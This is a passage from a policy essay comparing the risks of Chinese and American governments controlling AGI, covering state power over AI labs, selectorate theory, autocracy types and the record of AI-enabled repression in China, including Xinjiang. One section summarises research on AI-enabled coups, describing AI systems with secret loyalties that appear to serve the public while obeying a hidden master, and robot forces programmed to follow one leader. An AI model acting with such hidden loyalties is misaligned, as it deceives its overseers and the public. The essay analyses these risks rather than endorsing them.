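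Travel limits are the most direct precedent for controlling AI researchers. Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving if their departure might harm national security or interests. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China while the government reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

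Much of the state's power over companies does not depend on any particular statute. Officials influence an AI company's access to electricity, data centres and chips, and whether it may offer its services. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the state plans power stations and computing hubs together, and how it has used informal guidance to move state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. An AI company's managers would have cases like this in mind if an official informally asked for their model.

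### How a takeover could proceed

China has never taken over a leading private AI laboratory. The table separates actions officials have already taken from those that would be new.

| Step | Precedent | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the breakthrough | Public AI services have to register with regulators; China's premier met DeepSeek's founder in January 2025 | Officials recognise what an unreleased model can do |
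| Securing staff and weights | Travel limits and held passports | Officials guard the laboratory and move the weights to servers they control |
| Concentrating chips | State computing hubs; a 2023 Beijing plan to pool computing power across several clouds | The state orders large companies to give capacity to a rival |
| Directing use | State-appointed directors and content rules | Party leaders choose the tasks of a general system |
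| Handing it to the army | PLA requests for Chinese models on its own networks | A laboratory gives the PLA a model it has not released |

The plan could fail at the start if officials did not notice that a company was close to AGI. China's rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so a company that tests a model only internally does not have to register it. Laboratories also might not describe their work as AGI. Qian gives the example of the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that reported that a system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this work in terms of the government's targets for AI adoption, so an official looking only for announcements about AGI would have missed it.

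Once top leaders had decided to act, they could probably secure the staff and the weights within days, because the staff live in China, the weights are files, and the police answer to the Party. The main risk is that the company has already published the weights, since anyone could then have copied them. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable, which would make an order to secure the weights more useful. However, confining researchers would not make them productive, and a laboratory that still needed a few more discoveries could slow down when the state wanted faster progress.

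Chips would be harder to collect. Suppose a laboratory uses 5 percent of China's AI computing power and the state raises its share to 40 percent. The laboratory would have eight times as much computing power as before, but only 4.5 times as much if half of the added chips were unsuitable (5 + 17.5 = 22.5 percent). Many would be unsuitable, because the chips are in different places and Huawei's need different software from Nvidia's. Chinese laboratories also use some computing power in other countries, where Beijing can't requisition it. Everyone else in China would lose more than a third of their computing power (35 of 95 percentage points), which would hurt the government's own programme to spread AI through the economy.

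Party leaders would then have to decide what to use the system for. Stokes points out that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes be unworkable. The security ministries, the industry ministry and the PLA would all want time on the same scarce chips, and Xi could personally settle only a limited number of these disputes. Foreign governments might also interfere. Stokes recommends that the United States plan how to stop China from developing AGI, and how to steal the technology if China gets it first.

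The military would probably be the slowest part of the state to use the model. A cyber unit could start using it quickly on an internal network, as PLA units have already asked to do with Chinese open-weight models. Connecting it to aircraft, ships and command systems would take much longer, and the officers in charge would have to rely on a procurement system that Xi's recent purges have badly disrupted. A takeover would therefore be much more likely to give AGI to the Party leadership than to give the PLA an AGI it could use well.

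### American powers over AI companies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies accept contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Donald Trump used the act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. In 2023 Joe Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their most powerful models, under an order that Trump later revoked.

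The act could help an American president concentrate chips, since allocating scarce goods is one of its main purposes. But its power to compel work excludes employment contracts, so a president could not use it to make a researcher stay at a laboratory. No court has decided whether the act can force a company to hand over a model's weights or remove its safeguards.

Officials came close to testing this in February 2026, when they threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Negotiations failed because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance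 of Americans.

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that the company accused the government of violating its right to free speech and stretching the law on supply chains. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that its competitor OpenAI agreed to supply the Defense Department.

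US courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about a restricted model shutting down during an operation. The ruling left Anthropic barred from military contracts but free to do other business, and the company was considering an appeal to the full court.

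Anthropic refused the military's terms, kept control of its model and the limits on its use, and won part of its case. It says it lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation. The military found another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the American armed forces. If only one company had AGI, its refusal would matter far more, and the government would have a much stronger motive to compel it.

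The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, seems to have relied on requests. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account from early December. The agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on breaking encryption and to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA.

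VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA has since disputed the reports of a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. If VandeHei is right, American officials would be better placed to notice a breakthrough before its release than their Chinese counterparts appear to be under China's registration rules.

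### How a company could resist

A Chinese company could delay, claim technical difficulties, or look for a powerful official who preferred to leave the company alone. It could also remind the government that a takeover would frighten other entrepreneurs, which Beijing worries about. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the government promised private businesses stronger protection of their rights in a 2025 law. But Chinese courts are barred from hearing lawsuits against acts of state in national defence or foreign affairs, and the Party controls the courts and most of the press. A company's best chance would come before the order arrived, when it could still move people abroad or publish its weights. Founders who did either would take a serious personal risk, and the travel limits suggest that officials have already considered that companies might move people abroad.

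An American company can refuse a contract, go to court, speak to the press and lobby Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. Anthropic's partial victory belongs to the same tradition of companies challenging the government in court. But American judges often defer to the government on national security, as the Washington appeals court did, and secrecy rules could keep a company from explaining its case in public.

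Lawsuits also take time. The appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 200 days after Anthropic sued. Judges can issue temporary orders much sooner, but a government that already had a copy of the weights could use them while the case was pending.

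## What elections restrain in a government, and whether AGI would remove the restraint

People who fear a Chinese AGI more than an American one usually assume that elections would make American leaders use it more gently. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why elections might have that effect. The theory assumes that elected leaders are no kinder than dictators, and it gives citizens much more reason for comfort than it gives foreigners.

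### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. The "selectorate" is everyone with a formal say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the group within it whose support the leader needs to keep power. An American president's selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is close to half of those who vote. In China the coalition is far smaller. Nobody outside the leadership knows its size, but a reasonable guess is a few hundred or a few thousand senior officials and generals. The Party's Central Committee had 205 full members when it took office in 2022.

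Leaders can keep their supporters happy with private rewards, such as cash, jobs and immunity from prosecution, which go only to the supporters. They can also provide public goods, such as clean air and honest courts, which benefit everyone. The size of the coalition determines which is the better buy. Take a leader with $1 billion to spend:

- Shared among 1,000 supporters, it gives each of them $1,000,000.
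- Shared among 50 million supporters, it gives each of them $20.

Suppose the same $1 billion could instead pay for flood defences worth $100 to each person in the country. The 1,000 supporters would each still prefer the million dollars. The 50 million would prefer the flood defences, as would any coalition of more than 10 million, because each member's share of the cash would be less than $100.

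The reasoning also works in general. Let *M* be the budget, *W* the size of the winning coalition, *x* the quantity of public goods, *p* the price of one unit, and *v*(*x*) the value of those goods to one supporter, which rises more slowly as *x* grows. If the leader hands out the rest of the budget as cash, each supporter gets *v*(*x*) + (*M* − *px*)/*W*. This total peaks where *v*′(*x*) = *p*/*W*, when one more unit of public goods is worth one supporter's share of its cost. A larger coalition makes that share smaller, so the leader buys more public goods. The full model in the book is more complex and includes a challenger who bids for the same supporters.

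The challenger matters because supporters can defect, although the new leader may soon drop a defector. This risk is greatest where the coalition is a tiny part of the selectorate. If the selectorate in China is the Party's roughly 100 million members and the coalition is 1,000 people, almost any supporter is replaceable and has a strong reason to stay loyal. The leader can then spend less on keeping supporters loyal and has more money to use as they choose.

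Researchers dispute how well the theory fits the facts. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the book's statistics and found that few of the results survived once they controlled properly for democracy. Morrow and his co-authors on the book replied with new tests that they thought upheld the main results. The underlying problem is that countries with large coalitions usually also have independent courts and a free press, so it is hard to tell which of the three produces the effects that the theory attributes to large coalitions.

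China is also an awkward case for the theory. Its leaders depend on a small coalition, yet they have built a huge high-speed rail network and eliminated malaria, which democratic India has not. The theory can explain some of this, because healthy and productive people bring in more revenue. But on that explanation, people are treated well partly because they are economically useful, and AGI could do much of their work.

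### What the theory predicts for people outside the coalition

The theory does not assume that a leader cares about people outside the coalition. In a democracy, people who voted for the loser still do fairly well, because a government can't easily deny them clean air or honest courts, and because the leader may need their votes next time. These incentives give less protection to a small minority whose votes the leader never expects to need, and none to people who can't vote. Most Black Americans in the Deep South could not vote before 1965, and elected governments there abused them for decades.

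Foreigners don't vote in either country, so an elected leader who harms them suffers politically only if voters object, perhaps because their own soldiers are dying, their taxes are rising or they think the harm is wrong. Moral objections can matter a good deal, as they did for many American opponents of the Vietnam War, but only if voters find out about the harm.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that elected leaders will pick wars that look winnable and put more effort into winning them than leaders with small coalitions do. A leader with a small coalition can lose a war and still reward the supporters he needs, but an elected leader can't. This caution about defeat would still allow an attack on a much weaker country, and most countries might be much weaker than one with AGI. If robots did the fighting, the leader would not have to explain dead soldiers to voters either.

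Selectorate theory therefore supports the claim about ruthlessness fairly well for a country's own citizens and poorly for everyone else.

### Restraints that are not electoral

Courts can stop a leader between elections. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic is a recent American example, whereas Chinese judges answer to the Party. But courts have no troops, so their rulings only work if officials carry them out. Courts and voters can't punish what they don't know about, so the press helps both by reporting what leaders do.

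Dictators have more to fear from the people around them than from the public. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Rival elites do restrain a dictator, but mostly in how he treats them. A dictator who fears a coup may purge his generals, which does nothing for ordinary people.

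Public anger can still matter. In December 2022 the Chinese government dropped most of its "zero-COVID" controls, less than two weeks after protests against them in several cities. The virus was already spreading despite the controls and the economy was suffering, so it is unclear how much the protests contributed to the decision.

Every ruler also needs soldiers and officials to obey. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the PLA's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The Party jailed Xu, and other units carried out the order. In Moscow two years later, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during a coup by Communist hardliners, and the coup collapsed within days.

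In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why refusals have such different effects. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. What each soldier does depends on what he expects the others to do, so plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. A tenth of an army can succeed even if the rest privately dislikes the new leader, as long as they think everyone else has accepted the change. By the same logic, Xu's refusal failed because it didn't persuade other commanders that the army as a whole would refuse.

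### Where Xi's China falls among autocracies

Autocracies differ greatly in how much insiders can restrain the leader. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks sorts them by whether insiders can punish the leader and whether the people around the leader are mainly civilians or soldiers.

| | Civilian regime | Military regime |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can punish the leader | Machine | Junta |
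| Insiders cannot punish the leader | Boss | Strongman |

Weeks finds that the autocracies classed as "machines" start military conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while other types of autocracy start more. In a machine, civilian insiders can remove a leader who loses a war, and they tend to be less attracted to force than career soldiers are. A "boss", a civilian leader whom insiders can't readily remove, can survive a defeat, as Saddam Hussein did after Iraq's in 1991. Advisers whose careers depend on a boss also tend to tell him what he wants to hear. If Weeks is right, a government can be cautious abroad without competitive elections, as long as someone can remove its leader.

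Weeks judges how personal a regime is by asking, for example, whether high office depends on the leader's favour, whether the leader personally controls the security forces, and whether the ruling party's top committee simply approves the leader's decisions. China under Hu Jintao looked like a "machine", Weeks's term for a civilian regime that its leader does not personally dominate. Hu shared power with the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, and handed over the Party leadership after ten years.

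In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and Xi's more powerful jobs, as head of the Party and the Central Military Commission, had no such formal limit. But the presidential limit had given insiders a date by which they could expect a leader to leave, and a reason to build ties with a successor. Xi took a third term as Party leader in October 2022 and filled the Standing Committee with allies. Purges have since emptied most of the seats on the military commission.

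Judged by Weeks's questions, Xi's China is now much closer to a "boss" regime than to a "machine." The purges could mean that Xi still sees dangerous rivals, since a completely secure leader wouldn't need to keep removing generals. But he removed the generals without any visible resistance, which suggests that they had little power to remove him.

The best reason to fear how Xi would use AGI is that power is concentrated in one person, and that could change without an election. Restraint would increase if a successor restored collective leadership, and it would decrease in the United States if a president bypassed Congress and the courts.

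### Amodei's argument about human helpers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI would remove the restraint that comes from needing people to obey. He thinks today's autocrats have to hold back because they depend on human helpers, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", and that machines would have no such limits.

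Repression has always needed a lot of people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informers, who together made up about one in 60 of the country's 16 million people. Any of them could have slacked off, leaked documents or refused an order.

Amodei describes four uses of AI that could help a government seize or keep power. Each replaces people the government now has to rely on. Armed drones could do the work of soldiers. Surveillance systems could do the work of informers by reading everyone's messages and listing the people who disagree with the government, including those who had never said so openly. Personalised propaganda could win loyalty that a ruler would otherwise have to buy. An AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could replace advisers who might object.

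In selectorate theory's terms, AI shrinks the winning coalition. Suppose a ruler pays 1,000 commanders and officials $1 million each, and AI takes over the work of 900 of them. The ruler can pay the other 100 the same amount as before and keep $900 million. The ruler also has even less reason to build flood defences. If AI also does most of the country's paid work, the ruler no longer needs healthy and educated citizens for their taxes.

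There is good reason to discount the argument somewhat, because human reluctance has been a weak restraint on everyday cruelty. The worst regimes of the twentieth century found plenty of people willing to run camps and sign death warrants. Refusals have mattered more in crises, when a government could fall because its troops wouldn't shoot. AI may therefore do more to make autocracies permanent than to make them crueller. Amodei also warns that AI-enabled repression could be extremely hard to reform or overthrow.

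The ruler would still need a coalition, because somebody has to build the drones, supply them with power and update their software. An engineer who could put a back door into an army's control system might be much harder to replace than a general, and so could demand more from the ruler. All of this also assumes that the machines do what the ruler wants.

### The same machines in a democracy

The obvious reply to Amodei is that AI would also shrink the coalition a leader needs to stay in power in a democracy. A president would need fewer people's help to ignore an election result, even though winning the election would take as many votes as before.

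*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this reply by describing three ways a small group could use AI to take power. AI systems could openly answer to one leader ("singular loyalties"), or they could appear to serve the public while secretly serving someone else ("secret loyalties"). A small group could also have far better AI than its opponents and use it to outmanoeuvre them ("exclusive access"). The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence?* lists the three under these names.

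In the interview with Filan, Davidson distinguishes military coups from "executive coups", in which a leader who took office legally removes the checks on their power one by one. Davidson's clearest case is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well and executive coups less well, so executive coups are the more realistic danger in the United States.

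A leader attempting an executive coup today needs many helpers and must give them a justification they can accept. AI could reduce the need for helpers throughout the government. In the civil service, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and avoid human checks and balances.

The army is the starkest example. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president attempting a coup could expect very little help from them. Davidson points out that current law might well allow the military to program robots to follow only the president's orders. By Singh's logic, a plotter also wouldn't need all of the robots. It could be enough for 10 percent to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

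*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a conference paper, treats modern democracy as a historical exception and raises the worry that it depends on conditions automation would end. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that European elites gave ordinary people the vote in the nineteenth century largely because they feared revolution. If they are right, the vote becomes less secure once elites no longer need workers, who can strike, or soldiers, who might side with a crowd.

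Amodei accepts much of this. The essay ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying potential abuser of AI and "democracies competitive in AI" as the second. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the army as a police force. Amodei thinks governments could get round such safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate them, and that some safeguards are already eroding. For example, the American government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was loyal.

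The remaining argument for a difference between the two countries is that the first step, getting an army that obeys one person, is harder in the United States. A president would need Congress to fund it, officers and contractors to accept the software, and judges to let it stand. Any of them could still refuse, and journalists could report what was happening. In China, Xi already has final authority over the armed forces, so a robot army loyal to him would require new equipment but few changes to the law.

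This is a real advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader with an obedient AI army would use it ruthlessly half the time in either country. If a Chinese leader had a 60 percent chance of getting such an army and an American president had a 10 percent chance, the risk of ruthless use would be 30 percent in China and 5 percent in the United States. If American institutions weakened until the president's chance was 40 percent, the American risk would rise to 20 percent, and the gap between the countries would shrink from 25 percentage points to 10.

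The American advantage depends on what happens before AGI arrives, particularly on whom the law requires AGI systems to obey. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a mixed sign. A court protected the company from some of the punishment for refusing the military's terms, but the military went to another supplier.

### The forum debate

Much of the direct argument over whether a Chinese AGI would be worse than an American one has taken place on internet forums popular with people who work on AI safety. In the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, asked whether anyone had ever justified the assumption that it would be worse. The poster wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under either system.

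The best argument for preferring an American AGI was that Americans can change course. One commenter thought poorly of the country's leaders but pointed out that much can change every four years, so voters could respond during the early years of AGI. If most people lost their jobs, for instance, American politics would probably shift very quickly towards redistribution. This argument holds even if American leaders aren't good people, as long as there is a way to correct their mistakes.

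For elections to restrain a leader, one must also take place before the leader becomes impossible to remove. The United States holds federal elections every two years, so if AGI arrived at a random moment and a leader needed six months to reach that point, the chance of an election in that time would be only 25 percent. If the process took three years, there would certainly be at least one. The argument that elections restrain a government is therefore strong if AGI transforms society slowly, and weak if a government can use AGI to make its power permanent within months.

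Another commenter thought the Party would share the wealth from AGI more fairly than the United States would, since American productivity gains had gone mostly to the rich for decades. Others replied that Xi has spoken against "welfarism" and tends to fight recessions with industrial investment instead of help for consumers. Neither country's record is a good guide, because neither has ever had as much wealth to share as AGI would create.

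The strongest sceptical argument, which became more prominent as the debate continued into 2026, is that an AGI that obeyed its owner would serve whoever was in office when it arrived, rather than democracy itself. Politicians who reach the top in either country have usually wanted power very badly, and leaders of the same country can differ from each other more than the two systems do. For someone in Kenya or Brazil, the character of the president or Party leader might matter more than how that person came to power.

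Some sceptics added that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have little reason to silence critics and might be generous. Selectorate theory doesn't rule this out, because a leader with money to spare can spend it on anyone. But entrenched dictatorships have seldom relaxed much, and North Korea's hasn't in more than 70 years. Even under a generous ruler, everyone would depend on one person's mood and have no remedy if it changed.

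The most direct reply to Amodei is *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the Party's use of AI. It argues that autocracy concerns how a country is governed internally, so anyone worried about threats to other countries should ask whether a government is aggressive.

A government's conduct abroad matters more to foreigners than whether it holds elections, but how it rules at home may affect them too. If Weeks is right that leaders whom insiders can't punish start more conflicts, Xi's removal of rivals since 2018 would be a reason for people outside China to worry, even if China's past conduct abroad had been entirely peaceful.

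## Testing the claim against the record of repression at home

The claim about ruthlessness has the most supporting evidence where the victims would be the rulers' own citizens. Political scientists have spent decades comparing how democracies and dictatorships treat their people. The Chinese police have been buying AI since the mid-2010s, so there is already a record of how the Party uses it.

### Democracy and repression across countries

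R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist, tried to count everyone governments murdered in the twentieth century, leaving out deaths in combat. In *Death by Government* (1994) he put the total for 1900 to 1987 at about 169 million. Democracies accounted for about 2 million of these deaths, and most of their victims were foreigners, such as civilians in bombed cities.

There are good reasons to distrust the totals. Rummel gathered published estimates of very uneven quality and settled on a figure within their range, so a few extremely high estimates could inflate the result. Tomislav Dulić checked the Yugoslav figures in 2004 and found them much too high. Rummel's 62 million for the Soviet Union is also far above what most specialists have accepted since the archives opened. The totals also depend on what counts as murder. Rummel at first left out China's great famine, then added 38 million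 deaths for it in 2005. He eventually added about 50 million for colonial rule as well, some of it by countries with elected parliaments at home.

Even if dictatorships killed only a quarter as many people as Rummel estimated, the total would still be about 42 million, some 20 times his original figure for democracies. But a few regimes, above all those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, did most of the killing, so the counts are better evidence about the worst dictatorships than about a typical one.

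Later researchers compared ordinary years as well as catastrophic ones. Davenport (2007) studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 and found that abuses depended especially on whether people took part in elections and parties competed in them. Democracy reduced violence such as killing and torture more than it reduced limits on speech and protest, and political conflict could outweigh its effect.

Partial democracy seems to reduce repression much less than full democracy does. Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, found no effect on abuses until a country reached about 8 out of 10 on a common scale called Polity, and a steady fall above that level. Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, found an even higher threshold in data for 1976 to 2001. They converted Polity's range of −10 to 10 into a score between 0 and 1 and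 compared it with each country's rating for political terror five years later. Researchers usually call a country democratic from 0.80 upwards, but only countries with the very highest scores had reliably better records. Competition between parties mattered most, and elections without it, or without limits on the executive, could make repression worse.

On this evidence, China could begin to hold partly free elections and still treat its people no better for years. The threshold also makes the American advantage less secure, because a country could lose much of the benefit while still holding elections. Polity's editors scored the United States at 5, or 0.75 when converted, for the end of 2020, during the dispute over that year's presidential election. That is below the usual line for a democracy. They soon raised the score to 8, or 0.90. A brief dip probably matters little, since police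 forces and courts don't change their habits in a few months, but a lasting one might matter a great deal.

Researchers still disagree about whether countries between full autocracy and full democracy suffer more political violence than those at either end. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, point to over 100 studies of the question, with inconclusive results. Researchers agree much more widely that full democracies repress least, as *When do democracies repress less* (2021) notes.

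Some of this agreement comes from how researchers define their terms. When a government jails opposition leaders, the same act lowers its democracy score and worsens its repression score. Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, also warn that the field's usual significance tests may have produced misleading results. They instead tested how well each factor predicted abuses in data the model had not seen. Democracy predicted some kinds of repression much better than others, which they attributed to this overlap in definitions. The link between democracy and less torture is therefore more reliable than the link between democracy and less censorship, because many people count a free press as part of democracy.

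### Restrained rulers or calmer opponents

Democracies could have better records on repression because their leaders hold back, or because fewer people challenge them. Political Violence at a Glance's *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (2015) describes an attempt to test these explanations against each other with African data. The research compared how governments responded to the same kind of challenge, such as a violent riot against the government or a strike at a private mine. Democracies were no less likely than other governments to kill dissidents.

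This finding weakens the claim. If it holds elsewhere, elections mostly work by persuading people to wait for the next vote. An elected government that faced a real revolt, perhaps over jobs lost to AGI, might shoot as readily as an unelected one. But the finding is preliminary and covers only one continent. People who riot in a democracy may also be unusually violent, since milder opponents have other ways to be heard.

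In *Book Talk*, an interview about their study of some 250 cases of severe repression between 1976 and 2006, Davenport and Appel (2022) leave the reason open. Davenport thinks elections can make protest seem unnecessary, and recalls activists who stood down when Barack Obama won. He also raises the possibility that some democracies are peaceful because they got rid of their most radical opponents earlier.

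Davenport and Appel are more confident about what ends severe repression. Becoming a democracy helped most, while sanctions, military intervention and public shaming from abroad did little. In their account, a small, closed group decides to use violence and then stops listening to outsiders. Appel adds that civil resistance matters indirectly, because it helps bring about democracy. A government that could use AI to prevent such resistance would therefore block the best-documented way for repression to end.

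### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether the technology works. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database compiled by software from news reports, which recorded 9,267 local protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

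The study then compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the numbers usually vary), police AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations the next quarter. By the study's averages, about 18 more events were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, when a typical prefecture signed 1.7 a quarter. A typical prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, and a single protest would have changed purchases very little.

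A booming city might have had both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but presumably not whether the police want new software. An algorithm chose which of 18 weather measures and their combinations best predicted local unrest, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

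Police forces also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is modest early evidence for Amodei's argument that AI reduces a government's need for human enforcers.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the police buy most where unrest is already common. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually encourages unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter (0.2265 ÷ 0.9176 = 0.25), and AI combined with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, nor did AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools. That last result counts against the idea that well-run cities simply have both more technology and less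 unrest.

The evidence on reduced unrest is still weaker than the evidence on purchases. In the basic test, if AI had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance about one time in twenty, which is borderline by the usual standard. Controlling for population strengthens the result. Only a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and nearly half were threats, such as threats to hold a boycott, but Beraja and colleagues found similar results for each type of event. The count is based on news reports, so it may also miss censored protests, although they argue that the authorities seldom censor local unrest.

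In the two years after a first police contract that followed unusually high unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firm's chance of starting to export tripled. Beraja and colleagues think access to police data partly explains these gains. Repression helped fund better civilian AI, which the police could then buy. They caution that China's stability does not depend mainly on AI, nor does its AI industry depend mainly on repression.

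None of this required military-civil fusion, since ordinary companies sold directly to the police. The study doesn't include a democracy for comparison, so it can't show that an elected government would have bought less after a riot.

### Xinjiang

The harshest use of such technology has been in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. From 2017 the authorities held, by common estimates, a million or more of them in camps. The police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose many of the people they investigated. A subsidiary of CETC, the state military electronics group, built the system, so technology and expertise moved from the arms industry to the police.

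Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system combined data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones, and home visits. It recorded details such as height, blood type, car colour, electricity use and relatives abroad. It could flag people for using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours, often leaving by the back door, or using a phone registered to someone else. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Officers then had to investigate the people it flagged and report back through the app.

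Leaked police documents, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in November 2019, show that IJOP produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities detained two thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and putting 706 in criminal detention.

Beijing says that it was fighting terrorism and that the camps were vocational schools. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. Xinjiang is the best evidence for the claim about ruthlessness, because officials knowingly used AI and mass data collection to gravely harm people, most of whom had broken no law. It is weaker evidence about what AGI would add. Simple software can check a phone for WhatsApp, and the harm came from the decision to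 lock people up for having it. A more capable system might wrongly flag fewer people as disloyal, but it might also identify many more people who were in fact disloyal.

Civilian companies supplied parts of the wider system. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that iFlytek, the speech company whose former subsidiary won PLA contracts, had helped the police ministry build a national database of voice recordings and supplied voice-collection equipment to police in Xinjiang. Its software could also handle Uyghur and Tibetan. In October 2019 the United States put iFlytek, Hikvision and several facial-recognition firms on an export blacklist over abuses in the region.

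The evidence is stronger for some firms than for others. Human Rights Watch first linked the facial-recognition company Megvii to the IJOP app because the app contained some of Megvii's code. It then corrected the report because the code did not work and Megvii did not seem to have collaborated on the app.

### Language models in censorship and policing

Older censorship software searches for banned words, so people evade it with allusions and jokes, which a language model can often understand. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 Chinese texts, some as recent as December 2024, assembled for a language model to sort by political sensitivity. They included complaints about corrupt police, comments on Taiwan, and an old saying about monkeys scattering when the tree falls, which can hint at a regime's collapse. The leak does not show who built the system, but the model's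 instructions mentioned "public opinion work", a phrase that usually refers to government censorship and propaganda.

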